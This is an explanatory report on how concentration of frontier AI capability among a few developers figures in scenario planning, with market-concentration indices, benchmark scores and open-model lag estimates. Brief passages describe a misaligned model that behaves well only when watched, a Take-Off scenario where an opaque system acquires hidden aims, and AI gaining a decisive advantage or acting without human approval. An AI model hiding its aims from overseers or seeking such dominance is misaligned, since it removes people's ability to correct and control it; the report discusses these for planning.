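# How concentration of AI capability among a few developers shapes future scenarios

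## What concentration of AI capability means, and what a driver is in scenario analysis

Capability concentration is the degree to which a few firms, states or people build and control the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. At the end of 2026 it is high. A handful of companies and research labs build the most powerful systems, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, a running survey of the industry. People who plan for the future of AI care about this because a world where three companies can build the best systems calls for different laws, treaties and precautions from a world where three hundred can. Nobody knows which of those worlds 2030 or 2040 will resemble, so planners write out several futures and test their plans against each.

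A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds AI models among the most capable in existence. (A model is the trained program itself, as distinct from the chatbot or coding tool that a customer sees.) One can defensibly count three frontier developers in one country, or seven or more in two countries if close followers are included. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as largely a contest between three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK's Government Office for Science, adds xAI in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combines many benchmarks into one Intelligence Index, where Anthropic has the leading public model and OpenAI the second. In late November Tom's Hardware, in *Beijing’s AI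 ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the best Chinese model on that index, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, well below the leader.

Public rankings cover only models that outsiders can test, but developers also have unreleased models. In April 2026 Anthropic had one, Claude Mythos Preview, whose cybersecurity skills had caught the attention of Wall Street and government officials. Mint recalled in *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5* that the company did not plan to make the model generally available and gave access only to a select group of organisations through a cybersecurity programme, Project Glasswing. A developer can also use a new model internally before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. This is called internal deployment. The most capable system on a given day may therefore be missing from every public ranking.

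### Few firms, few states, few people

The word "few" in the definition can refer to the number of firms able to build frontier models, the number of states with authority over those firms, or the number of people inside a single firm or government who decide what a model is for and who gets to use it.

These counts often differ, and China is the clearest case. According to Gul, dozens of Chinese firms make competitive models. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Meituan, a food-delivery company, entered the field in June 2026 with a model it trained entirely on Chinese chips. If one or two of these firms stumble, the country loses little. But they all operate under the same government, so the industry looks dispersed to someone worried about one company's mistakes but not to someone worried about what Beijing could do with AI. Gul's article is an opinion piece, and some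 of his examples are strong in a single field, as ByteDance is in video generation, so the dispersal he describes is mostly among firms slightly behind the frontier.

Competing American AI developers are subject to the same government, which can restrict access to their models. On 12 June 2026, the US government sent Anthropic an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter cited national security but gave no specific details. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that they returned on 1 July, after the government had lifted the controls. The government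 had also asked OpenAI to limit its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, as Sobhan reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). A foreign customer who had bought from both companies to reduce risk would still have depended on one government for access to their newest models.

The number of people in control is the hardest to establish from outside. Suppose the company with the best model in the world cannot deploy it without the agreement of its board, its safety staff and an outside auditor. If a founder could overrule them all, somebody would be much more likely to use the model for private ends, even though the number of firms and countries would be the same. The number of people in control matters for governments too. In Take-Off, the most extreme of the five futures that the Government Office for Science describes, the leading American companies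 have consolidated into a partnership with their government, which has the best systems to itself for months before allies or the public get them. It would matter a great deal how many people in that partnership could give the system an order and who could refuse to carry it out, which can't be determined by counting firms or states.

### Capability, market share and power

Economists usually gauge concentration by market share. For AI this can mislead, because a firm may sell a great deal of a model that is far from the best, or have the best model and sell none of it. Mythos Preview, for example, had almost no market share in April. Xiaomi, a maker of consumer products, released its first MiMo models in 2025, and Gul writes that within twelve months they accounted for nearly a fifth of the volume on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. That figure measures how much text the models processed,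 not how capable they are, and a cheap model that is good enough for routine work will process a lot of text. It also excludes customers who buy directly from a developer. Chinese developers look much smaller when measured by revenue: Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian criticizes a related confusion in American debates about China. People cite China's electricity supply, or the popularity of its freely downloadable models, as evidence that the country is catching up, although measures of general capability have consistently shown it months behind. Electricity is an input to AI, and popularity is one of its outcomes. Either may matter in its own right, but a planner who wants to know how good the best models are, and who has them, needs to look at the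 models themselves.

Power concentration, by contrast, means that a small group controls political or economic decisions. Capability concentration could lead to it, and much of the worry about AI rests on the expectation that it will, but capability does not automatically give a developer power. A company with the best model still has to obey court orders. In June 2026, for example, a government decided who could use models that Anthropic had built.

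### Scenarios, drivers and critical uncertainties

A forecast estimates what will happen, while a scenario is a coherent account of one plausible future, which planners use to test a plan rather than to predict. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), from the Government Office for Science, explains that most forecasting models project past trends forward. An analyst can vary the assumptions to get high, middle and low projections, but all of them assume that the system keeps working in the same way. That assumption may do no harm over a couple of years. Over twenty, the system itself may change, and if it does, all the projections will be wrong. Scenario writers allow for such changes from the start.

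Scenario planners begin with drivers, which are factors whose course changes which future comes about. Workshop participants list as many as they can, and the Government Office for Science advises them to include the direction of change, so "sustained economic growth in China" is a better entry than "the economy". They then place every driver on a chart, with importance on one axis and certainty of outcome on the other. For a pensions ministry, the ageing of the population is important and fairly certain, so the ministry should act on it now. Future immigration is also important but very hard to foresee, which makes it a critical uncertainty. Planners use critical uncertainties to distinguish one scenario from another. They can watch less important drivers or leave them alone.

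Concentration of AI capability is one of six critical uncertainties in the Government Office for Science's AI scenarios. Although the office expects the frontier market to stay highly concentrated towards 2030, concentration belongs among the uncertainties rather than with predictable trends such as population ageing, because that expectation could prove wrong. In one of the office's five scenarios, many companies and countries compete at the frontier, and a ministry that had planned only for a concentrated market would be poorly prepared.

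Why not attach a probability to each future and plan for the likeliest? Because in AI the people best placed to supply the probabilities do not agree. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI strategy, has gathered the evidence:

- In a large survey of AI experts by Grace and colleagues, respondents gave very different answers to many of the questions, and the answers shifted with the wording.
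- Forecasters like to start from a base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened before, and there are no earlier transitions to advanced AI to count.
- In a 2019 tournament on AI progress, run by the forecasting site Metaculus, the predictions narrowly beat chance according to one analysis. Another, on a different set of AI questions, was kinder.
- The Forecasting Research Institute brought AI specialists together with forecasters of proven skill and rewarded them for persuading each other. After months of debate the two groups still had not converged on the risk of human extinction from AI.

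Scenarios do not remove this difficulty. A plan that works in three futures out of four may be sound or reckless depending on how likely the fourth is, and someone has to guess that likelihood. Convergence Analysis makes the more modest case that scenarios help identify which guesses matter. Planners don't need probabilities for a plan that succeeds in every future, but if it fails in one, they can ask forecasters how likely that future is.

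### Building a two-by-two grid

A common method of building scenarios starts with two critical uncertainties. Planners draw each as a line between two opposite outcomes and cross the lines to make four quadrants, then name and describe the future in each quadrant. The Government Office for Science did this in a project on how British society might change by 2050, as part of the country's plans for net zero emissions. One axis ran from high to low growth and technical progress, and the other from low to high social cohesion and trust in institutions. The four scenarios included Slow Lane Society and Atomised Society.

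For AI, a planner could make concentration one axis and cooperation between states the other. A first sketch might look like this:

| | States agree on shared standards | States compete without them |
|---|---|---|
| **Few frontier developers** | Inspectors have a short list of firms to visit, and the firms' home governments set terms for everyone else | Each government guards its own leading firms and restricts who may use their models |
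| **Many frontier developers** | Rules exist, but inspectors must cover firms in many countries | Anyone can get a highly capable model, and no authority can enforce limits on its use |

The axes should be independent of each other, or some quadrants will describe futures that are barely possible. Concentration and the speed of AI progress would make a poor pair. The Government Office for Science reasons that very fast progress would probably come from large companies with vast amounts of data and computing power, while slower progress might let smaller developers catch up. It would therefore be hard to write a believable story for the quadrant with fast progress and many developers.

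Considering two uncertainties together, rather than separately, can also change which outcome of each seems better. Convergence Analysis gives the example of human-level AI arriving in five years or in twenty. The later date may look preferable on its own because it leaves more time to prepare. But if such systems turn out to be easy to make safe, their benefits might make the earlier date better.

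The number of futures, however, grows quickly as uncertainties are added. Two uncertainties with two outcomes each give four futures. Convergence Analysis discusses a study of European competition law by Hua and Belfield that had five variables, including the number of developers with comparable capability. Four of the variables had three possible values and one had six, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486 combinations. That was far too many to write up, so Hua and Belfield mostly took the variables one at a time, which doesn't show how their effects combine.

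### Who holds a model, and who can understand it

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model performs well. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private, and customers can use the model only through the developer's service.

Having a model's weights is not enough to understand them. A model may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developer or user did not intend, and nobody can detect this by reading the weights. Observing the model may not reveal it either, if the model behaves well whenever people are watching. Interpretability methods are used to work out from a model's internals what it computes and why it acts as it does, but so far they give only partial answers.

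Researchers have reason to study concentration and interpretability together because each alters the effect of the other. Concentration determines who holds the most capable systems, but even the holders can know only as much about them as interpretability methods reveal. When a few companies keep the weights of the best models to themselves, outsiders have much less to examine, and the Government Office for Science notes that closed models make some interpretability work harder. When the methods are weak, exclusive possession is less of an advantage than it appears. In Take-Off, the American partnership alone controls access to the leading system, but the system's internal reasoning has become too opaque to verify, and its operators do not know that it has acquired aims of its own. Better methods might let them find and remove those aims. The partnership would then have a system that reliably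 did what the partnership wanted, but whether that would make anyone else safer depends on who runs the partnership and who can overrule them.

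## How scenario studies use concentration

A two-by-two grid covers only two critical uncertainties, and people who plan for AI usually worry about more. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) started from five. The office developed these scenarios in a hurry to inform the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, and consulted more than 70 experts from industry, academia and government. In June 2026 it published the revised set that contains Take-Off. Both sets include concentration among their uncertainties, and several other studies use some of the same methods.

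### From 32 combinations to five stories

The office first chose its critical uncertainties: how capable AI would be, who would own it and have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and what the geopolitical setting would be. It placed concentration under ownership and access.

Each uncertainty then became an axis with two extreme but plausible ends for 2030, which made 32 combinations. The Government Office for Science tested each outcome against every other and threw out the implausible or incoherent combinations, which left 13. Experts voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative, and the office wrote those up as full narratives.

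Ownership differs considerably across the 2023 scenarios. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, technology firms control capable but narrow systems. In AI "Wild West", many different owners, including authoritarian states, run moderately capable systems, and authorities struggle with the sheer number of them. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, developers release highly capable open-source models, and accidents and misuse cause serious harm.

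### Checking futures in pairs

The reduction from 32 futures to 13 borrows from general morphological analysis, a technique for problems with many factors that can't sensibly be quantified. An analyst lists the factors and the possible values of each, then checks whether each pair of values could hold in the same world. The analyst keeps a future only if every pair of values in it passes this check.

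Here is a small example with three factors. The verdicts are illustrative, but the reasons for them come from the office's notes on how its uncertainties affect one another.

| Could both be true? | Few developers | Many developers | Weak security | Strong security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Fast progress** | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Few developers** | – | – | Yes | Yes |
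| **Many developers** | – | – | Yes | No |

Two of the analyst's twelve judgements are negative. One is that fast progress rules out having many frontier developers, because few could afford to progress that fast. The other is that having many developers rules out strong security, because open-weight models are hard to monitor and anyone can remove their safeguards with a little further training.

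Three factors with two values each make eight possible futures, and the two vetoes rule out three of them. The remaining five include all four futures with few developers and only one with many. That one has slow progress and weak security, and is roughly the Open Frontier scenario in the 2026 set.

Judging positions in pairs saves a lot of effort on larger problems. Six axes with five positions each would give 15,625 futures but only 375 pairs to judge. But the method misses conflicts that appear only when three positions are combined. A single cell can also change the results a lot. If the analyst decides that fast progress and many developers can coexist, perhaps because a leading developer publishes its weights, then a future with fast progress, many developers and weak security returns to the list. That future is close to Unpredictable Advanced AI, a scenario the office's experts thought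 worth writing up in 2023. The other veto is also debatable, since the office notes that outsiders can test and study open-weight models more easily than closed ones.

### The 2026 scores

For the update, the office kept its uncertainties largely the same but added labour displacement as a sixth, to separate how widely people use AI from how it affects their jobs. It also rewrote the evidence and the stories, and scored every scenario from 1 to 5 on each axis.

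On the axis for concentration, "Distribution and model access", a low score means high concentration. At 1, "Frontier AI development is monopolised by a few companies and countries", closed-weight models are far better than open-weight ones, and high costs and restricted releases keep most of the public away from the best systems. At 5, "Many companies and countries compete at the frontier", open and closed models are about equally good, and everyone can get and afford the best systems.

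| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and model access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A 5 for security means AI systems mostly do what people intend and misuse is limited. A 5 for labour displacement means AI mainly replaces workers rather than helping them. The scores are relative to what the office thinks plausible for 2030, so even a 1 for capability describes systems substantially better than those of 2026.

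Transformation Economy, in which two American companies make the leading systems, scores 1 for distribution. Take-Off scores 2, even though its single partnership between companies and government sounds more concentrated. This is probably because the axis combines several things. Open-weight models in Transformation Economy are about 18 months behind the frontier, while in Take-Off the public can use systems only about six months behind, at affordable prices, and China is close behind the United States. Someone worried about access might accept this ordering, but someone worried about how few people control the best system would want to reverse it.

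Comparing the scenarios in the table doesn't show the effect of concentration, because they differ in other ways too. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score, and the more concentrated of the two has much higher unemployment and far less cooperation between countries, but they also differ on all five of the other axes. Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same problem. To isolate the effect of concentration, the office would need to write two scenarios that differed only in who had the best models, and then argue for every consequence.

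### Other ways to draw the axes

*The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, builds its scenarios mainly on two variables, the speed of AI progress and how centralised development is. Progress is fast if AI takes over much of AI research, and gradual if it plateaus. Development is either centralised under one dominant actor or spread across several competitors. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) tell the study's five stories in full in *Advanced AI*, each with two endings. They concede that they have not defined the two variables precisely. In Big AI, their story about corporate dominance, three companies are in charge rather than one.

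Big AI begins with high training costs that keep newcomers out, American control of the chip supply, and growing restrictions on advanced open-weight models. By mid-2027, three American companies have about 85% of the world market for advanced AI systems. In the ending called The Agent Economy, AI agents do an estimated 40% of all cognitive work in the American economy by 2029. Profits rise sharply and prices fall, but unemployment rises, particularly among graduates.

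In the other ending, Silicon Blackmail, the three companies realise how much everyone depends on them. When the European Union tries to tighten its data protection rules, they coordinate their response and warn that they may have to offer Europeans a much worse service or leave. The EU weakens its plans. The companies make similar threats to American states that want to audit the AI used in hiring and lending. By 2029 governments still hold elections and keep their formal powers, but they write regulations so as not to provoke the companies.

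Both endings follow from the same market, so concentration can't explain why they differ. To reach the blackmail ending, Özcan and colleagues also have to assume that three competitors act together and that governments give in. Either assumption could be wrong. For example, one company might stay in Europe to win the customers its rivals abandoned.

Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, leaves concentration off the axes and asks what would produce it. One of his variables is how interchangeable models become, and the other is how much capital it takes to build a competitive one:

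- In Generic AI, models are cheap to build and interchangeable, rather like medicines whose patents have expired.
- In Brent Crude AI, they are interchangeable but expensive to produce, so only very large companies can supply them, as with oil.
- In Specialized Frontiers, general models are largely interchangeable, but firms with unusual data or close ties to an industry keep an advantage in their own fields.
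- In Big AI (he uses the same name as Özcan and colleagues), each generation of models needs more capital, computing power and private data than the last, and only the largest technology companies can keep up.

Gahntz finds a risk of excessive concentration in all four scenarios, though not always among model developers. The Generic AI scenario has many developers, but European users would still run their models on chips and in data centres that belong to others. Suppliers of chips and computing power do well in every scenario. A planner who counted only frontier developers would miss the risk of concentration in Generic AI.

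*How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), from the American research organisation RAND, focuses more on which countries gain. It describes eight scenarios about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. In The New '90s, centralised development strengthens the United States while other countries trail behind. In Cold War 2, decentralised development strengthens its rivals, especially China. In The Corked Bottle, the world halts AGI development. Having many frontier developers can be a threat or an opportunity, depending on the country. It is bad for the United States in Cold War 2, but in the British office's Open Frontier it makes middle powers less dependent on the United States.

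Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, use scenarios to work out what a government would need to be able to do in an emergency. They consider four kinds of crisis and give each three axes with two ends, which makes eight combinations per kind. Three of the kinds have an axis for how concentrated a capability's deployment is, or access to it: people losing control of an AI system, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Concentration affects the response because officials can telephone the company if only one runs a dangerous model, but can't reach everyone who has downloaded a copy.

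For the remaining kind of crisis, in which a small group uses AI to seize power, the axes are whether anyone intends the outcome, whether the actor has legitimate authority, and whether the AI acts without human approval. Mengesha and colleagues don't use concentration as an axis here, perhaps because such a crisis already presupposes a good deal of it. In a pilot, they rated 13 of the 65 government capabilities they list, and the need for these capabilities varied about as much within one kind of crisis as between kinds. If this holds up, a government would learn more from asking how concentrated access is than from knowing only that the crisis is, say, a cyberattack. The result is tentative, though, because each capability received at most two ratings.

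### Cause or consequence of fast progress?

The studies disagree about whether concentration helps cause fast progress or results from it. The older literature mostly treated it as a result. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed how one AI system might improve itself so quickly that it gained a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate the world. The alternative was a multipolar world, in which no single system got that far ahead.

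Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, an English version of a 2018 paper, doubts that a modest lead would be enough for an AI system to be sure of beating its rivals. The system would have to predict what they will do, and prediction gets harder very quickly as situations become more complicated. If a problem's difficulty doubles with every added variable, a thousand times more computing power lets a system handle only about ten more variables. Takahashi does allow that a system which got ahead by luck might make a temporary advantage permanent before the others caught up. When Kilian and colleagues surveyed experts in the public and private sectors for a 2023 paper on the risks of high-level AI, respondents were more confident about a future with many AI agents than about one with a single powerful agent.

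The Government Office for Science largely treats concentration as a condition for very fast progress rather than a result of it, because it expects such progress to need the resources of large companies. It qualifies this by noting that the gap between open and closed models has narrowed even during rapid progress. It adds that a six-month lag matters much less when the frontier is moving slowly.

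Özcan and colleagues describe a feedback loop in their Take-off scenario. The leading American and Chinese developers use AI agents to speed up their research to three times its previous pace, and pull away from their domestic competitors. Up to that point, fast progress causes the concentration. Then the Chinese company, worried that American firms will dominate the world, publishes the weights of two smaller versions of its superintelligent system. Second-tier companies soon have superintelligent models too, and terrorists use a modified copy of one of the published models to plan a biological attack.

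So that scenario combines fast progress with wide access, a combination the small grid above ruled out. In the British Take-Off, notable developers stop publishing weights, both to protect them and to prevent misuse. The two scenarios have similar technology but rest on different guesses about what a company would do with it, and a theory of how AI improves won't show which guess is right.

The effect of breaking up the leading AI companies depends partly on whether concentration causes fast progress or results from it. If fast progress depends on a few companies having enormous resources, a break-up should slow AI down, which some governments might welcome and others would oppose. If concentration results from AI speeding up AI research, a break-up might achieve little, because whichever new company automated its research best would pull ahead again. On Gahntz's view, the indicator to watch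 would be the cost of building a competitive model. A scenario can be coherent under any of these assumptions, so its coherence isn't evidence for the one it uses.

### Objections to the method, and the planners' replies

The Government Office for Science's axes are not independent, although they should be according to its own glossary. In the table, no scenario that scores 3 or more for capability scores above 3 for distribution. The 2023 set included a future in which very good models are widespread, but the set in the table does not.

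This has already affected how people use the scenarios. When the UK's Department of Health and Social Care adapted them, it assumed that AI would be highly capable and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. That was a reasonable choice for a health ministry, but it also removed most of the uncertainty about concentration, because it dropped the only scenario in which many companies and countries compete at the frontier.

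Planners can reply that real uncertainties affect one another, and that the consistency check exists to account for this. That is a fair defence of the check, but it means that much of the argument about concentration is contained in the cells of a grid, which readers need to see in order to disagree with it.

Another complaint is that planners choose scenarios for contrast. The British experts voted for diversity, and the Centre for Future Generations wanted stories that were "thought-provoking", so two highly concentrated futures out of five do not imply a 40% chance of high concentration. Mengesha and colleagues defend variety with examples of planning that lacked it. American emergency planners once used 15 national planning scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities leaned heavily towards it. Britain had influenza at the top of its list of risks from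 2008 to 2020 and did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. Choosing axes in advance and covering every combination makes bias visible to others, though it doesn't remove it, as Mengesha and colleagues admit.

They also admit that leaving out probabilities is not neutral. If every scenario counts equally, whoever chooses the scenarios also sets their weights. The Government Office for Science declines to estimate likelihoods, but it made a judgement of likelihood when it discarded some combinations as implausible.

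Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, another RAND study, answer that defence planners don't wait for agreement on the odds. They prepare for a conflict over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001 because such events are plausible and would be terrible, even if the chance is low. This is convincing for cheap preparations, such as deciding in advance which agency would take charge of an AI emergency, and Mengesha and colleagues judged that each crisis in their collection could occur in at least two of the British office's five worlds. It's less convincing for expensive commitments. A national frontier model might be worth a great deal to Britain in Transformation Economy and very little in Open Frontier, where British firms could choose between American, European and Chinese suppliers, so a minister with a limited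 budget would still have to guess which scenario is more likely before funding one.

The British scenarios also leave out any new policy by the British government. The office calls this "policy off", and it is sensible because a story that already contained a successful policy would be no use for testing that policy. In the 2023 set, the office also deliberately excluded any future that was largely benign, while conceding that a government doing nothing until 2030 was implausible. Augmented Growth, new in 2026, gives a more balanced picture but doesn't fully follow the policy-off rule. In it, the Five Eyes countries, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain, have agreed on shared safety standards, so the British government must have done something.

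For concentration, the larger difficulty is that the rule covers only one government. Take-Off's plot includes a partnership between the American government and its leading companies. A British official can treat that partnership as an outside event, but an official in Washington would be reading about decisions their own government still has to make.

Finally, a vivid scenario can be too persuasive. Europe 2031, by a group of investors, AI researchers and security specialists, imagines a Europe that depends on foreign frontier models and gradually becomes irrelevant. The writer frederike, in *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast*, shares much of its concern but objects that it hides most of its assumptions. The scenario describes the consequences of doing nothing in detail but ignores the consequences of spending billions on a premise that turns out to be false. In the meetings frederike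 attended afterwards, discussion shifted within weeks from how Europe could become sovereign to how it could get access to proprietary frontier models at any price.

Added detail can make a scenario seem more likely. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was, and asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave the higher probability, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. Özcan and colleagues' version of the Big AI scenario rests on four stated assumptions. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, all four would hold only about 41% of the time. Adding uncertain details, such as dates or market shares, would lower the scenario's probability further.

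Özcan and colleagues at least list those assumptions before the story, so a reader can challenge each one. Having several stories also helps. An official who wants to spend heavily on a national model after reading Transformation Economy can check what the money would buy in Open Frontier. Someone who reads only Europe 2031 can't make that comparison.

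## How concentrated AI capability is now

Planners need a measure of current concentration to judge whether a future would be more concentrated, but the available measures give very different results. Measured by who releases AI models, the industry looks about as concentrated as one with twenty developers of equal size. Only one company supplies the machines that print the most advanced chips. On tests of the models, a small group of American companies leads, with Chinese developers some months behind.

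### Market shares along the supply chain

Competition authorities often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which adds up the squares of all the market shares. If the firms in a market have shares of s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ, in per cent, then

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage shares. Four equal firms have 25% each, so their index is 4 × 25² = 2,500. If one grew to 70% and the others shrank to 10% each, the index would be 70² + 3 × 10² = 5,200. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms with the same score, so a market at 5,200 is as concentrated as one with about 1.9 equal firms. American authorities treat markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

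Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied this index to each layer of AI supply, from the models customers use to the minerals in the chips. The last column here shows the result of division.

| Layer | Largest share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model usage | 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% for the top three firms | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
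| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1 |

High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip, and advanced packaging joins the two into a working unit. Lithography machines print the circuits. Earlier in the supply chain, China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips. Akimitsu argues from figures like these that the debate about competition in AI focuses on the layer that needs it least.

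That argument is persuasive about supply. A government worried about losing access to chips should look at packaging and lithography before chatbots. But the low concentration figure for models measures usage, and it comes from a single day in July 2026 on OpenRouter, the marketplace where Xiaomi's cheap models did well. Marketplace customers are probably the most willing to switch between models, so usage may be more concentrated elsewhere.

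Amazon, Microsoft and Google together take 63% of cloud revenue, which is the closest of these figures to a measure of who owns AI computing power. Akimitsu calls it a proxy because it measures revenue, not installed capacity. Cloud revenue includes much ordinary business computing and excludes chips that a company keeps for its own models, so a developer with enormous private data centres could account for very little of it. The supply of AI chips is much more concentrated than the cloud market. One company sells about 86% of them, which would put the HHI at about 7,400 even if all its competitors were tiny.

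### Developers and countries

Akimitsu also calculated the index from the number of frontier models each organisation released, using Epoch AI's data. The index by developer was around 490 in 2025, about what it would be if twenty developers had each released the same number of models. The index by country rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026.

Part of this contrast is arithmetic. Grouping firms by country can only raise the index, because the square of a sum of shares is larger than the sum of their squares. If twenty developers had 5% each, and half were American and half Chinese, the index would be 20 × 5² = 500 by developer and 2 × 50² = 5,000 by country.

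The 2026 figure is also sensitive to small changes. It covers only 23 models released by July, and Akimitsu calls it provisional. If every model has one home country, an index of 5,539 means that three countries released 16, 6 and 1 models. Moving two models from the largest country to the second would reduce the index to about 4,900. The rise up to 2025 is better supported, since that year's data include 164 models. Chinese organisations released 79 of them and American ones 68, and those two shares alone give an index of about 4,000.

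None of these counts shows who has the most capable model. In a count of releases, a developer with ten middling models counts for more than one with a single model better than all ten. China released more frontier models than the United States in 2025 without having the best one. Usage doesn't show who has the best model either. In July 2026 Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter and American developers for 33%. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found Chinese open-weight models in wide use across the American economy, although much of that use is hard to track. It attributed their popularity to low cost, easy customisation and performance near the frontier.

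### Scores for the best models

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) compares how capable models are by combining the results of many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI estimates how hard each benchmark is from the results of models tested on several of them, and gives more weight to the harder and more informative ones. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, fixed at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of task that a model could complete, as measured by the research group METR.

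These were among the highest scores that Epoch AI had recorded by late May 2026, with one model for each developer:

| Developer | Country | Model | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark | 155.1 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 151.6 |
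| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.6 Max Preview | 150.2 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.1 (open-weight) | 149.9 |

The table gives scores rather than market shares, so we can't sensibly use it to calculate an HHI. We can only choose a cut-off and count the developers above it. Four developers, all American, are within 5 points of the top score, and seven developers from two countries are within 10. The order of the top four isn't reliable, because the uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 Pro, about 156 to 167, overlaps with the ranges for the other three.

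Ownership of computing power is an imperfect guide to capability. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that xAI used 86 times as much computation to train Grok 4 in 2025 as Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5, which came out half a year later and scored slightly higher.

All the leading developers have released newer models since May. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and took first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026). The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware. This gap can't be compared with the one in July, when Artificial Analysis (2026) placed the earlier Kimi K3 within three points of the previous Fable, because the firm changed its method in between.

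The lead in AI capability changes often. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year after its release in March 2023, but the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Top capability is therefore concentrated in a group of companies, and a plan that assumes one permanent leader would fit the recent record poorly.

### The lag in months

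A gap of 8 points means little to most people, so analysts convert it into a lag, the time by which one model trails the most capable one. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. For each day in the 2026 period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better.

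The four-month figure depends on a generous definition of catching up. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates them many times from resampled benchmark results, and counts an open-weight model as caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of those recalculations. If its actual score has to be higher, the average lag grows to six months. The definition matters for Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 at the end of May, still below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released more than six months earlier. A rough check gives a similar lag. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace it takes about seven months to gain 8 points.

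The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated a longer lag. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model it considered China's most capable, and put it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek had presented the model as roughly equal to the American models of early 2026. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, though nearly level with the best American models in mathematics.

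CAISI is part of a government that wants to stay ahead of China, and The Decoder suspects a political agenda. A more ordinary explanation for at least some of the disagreement is that CAISI used tests whose questions are not public. Developers can tune their models to do well on public benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that open-weight developers do this more than others. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, put open-weight models 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

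Estimates for cybersecurity mostly fall in between. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, was 6 to 7 months behind. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated a gap of 4 to 7 months.

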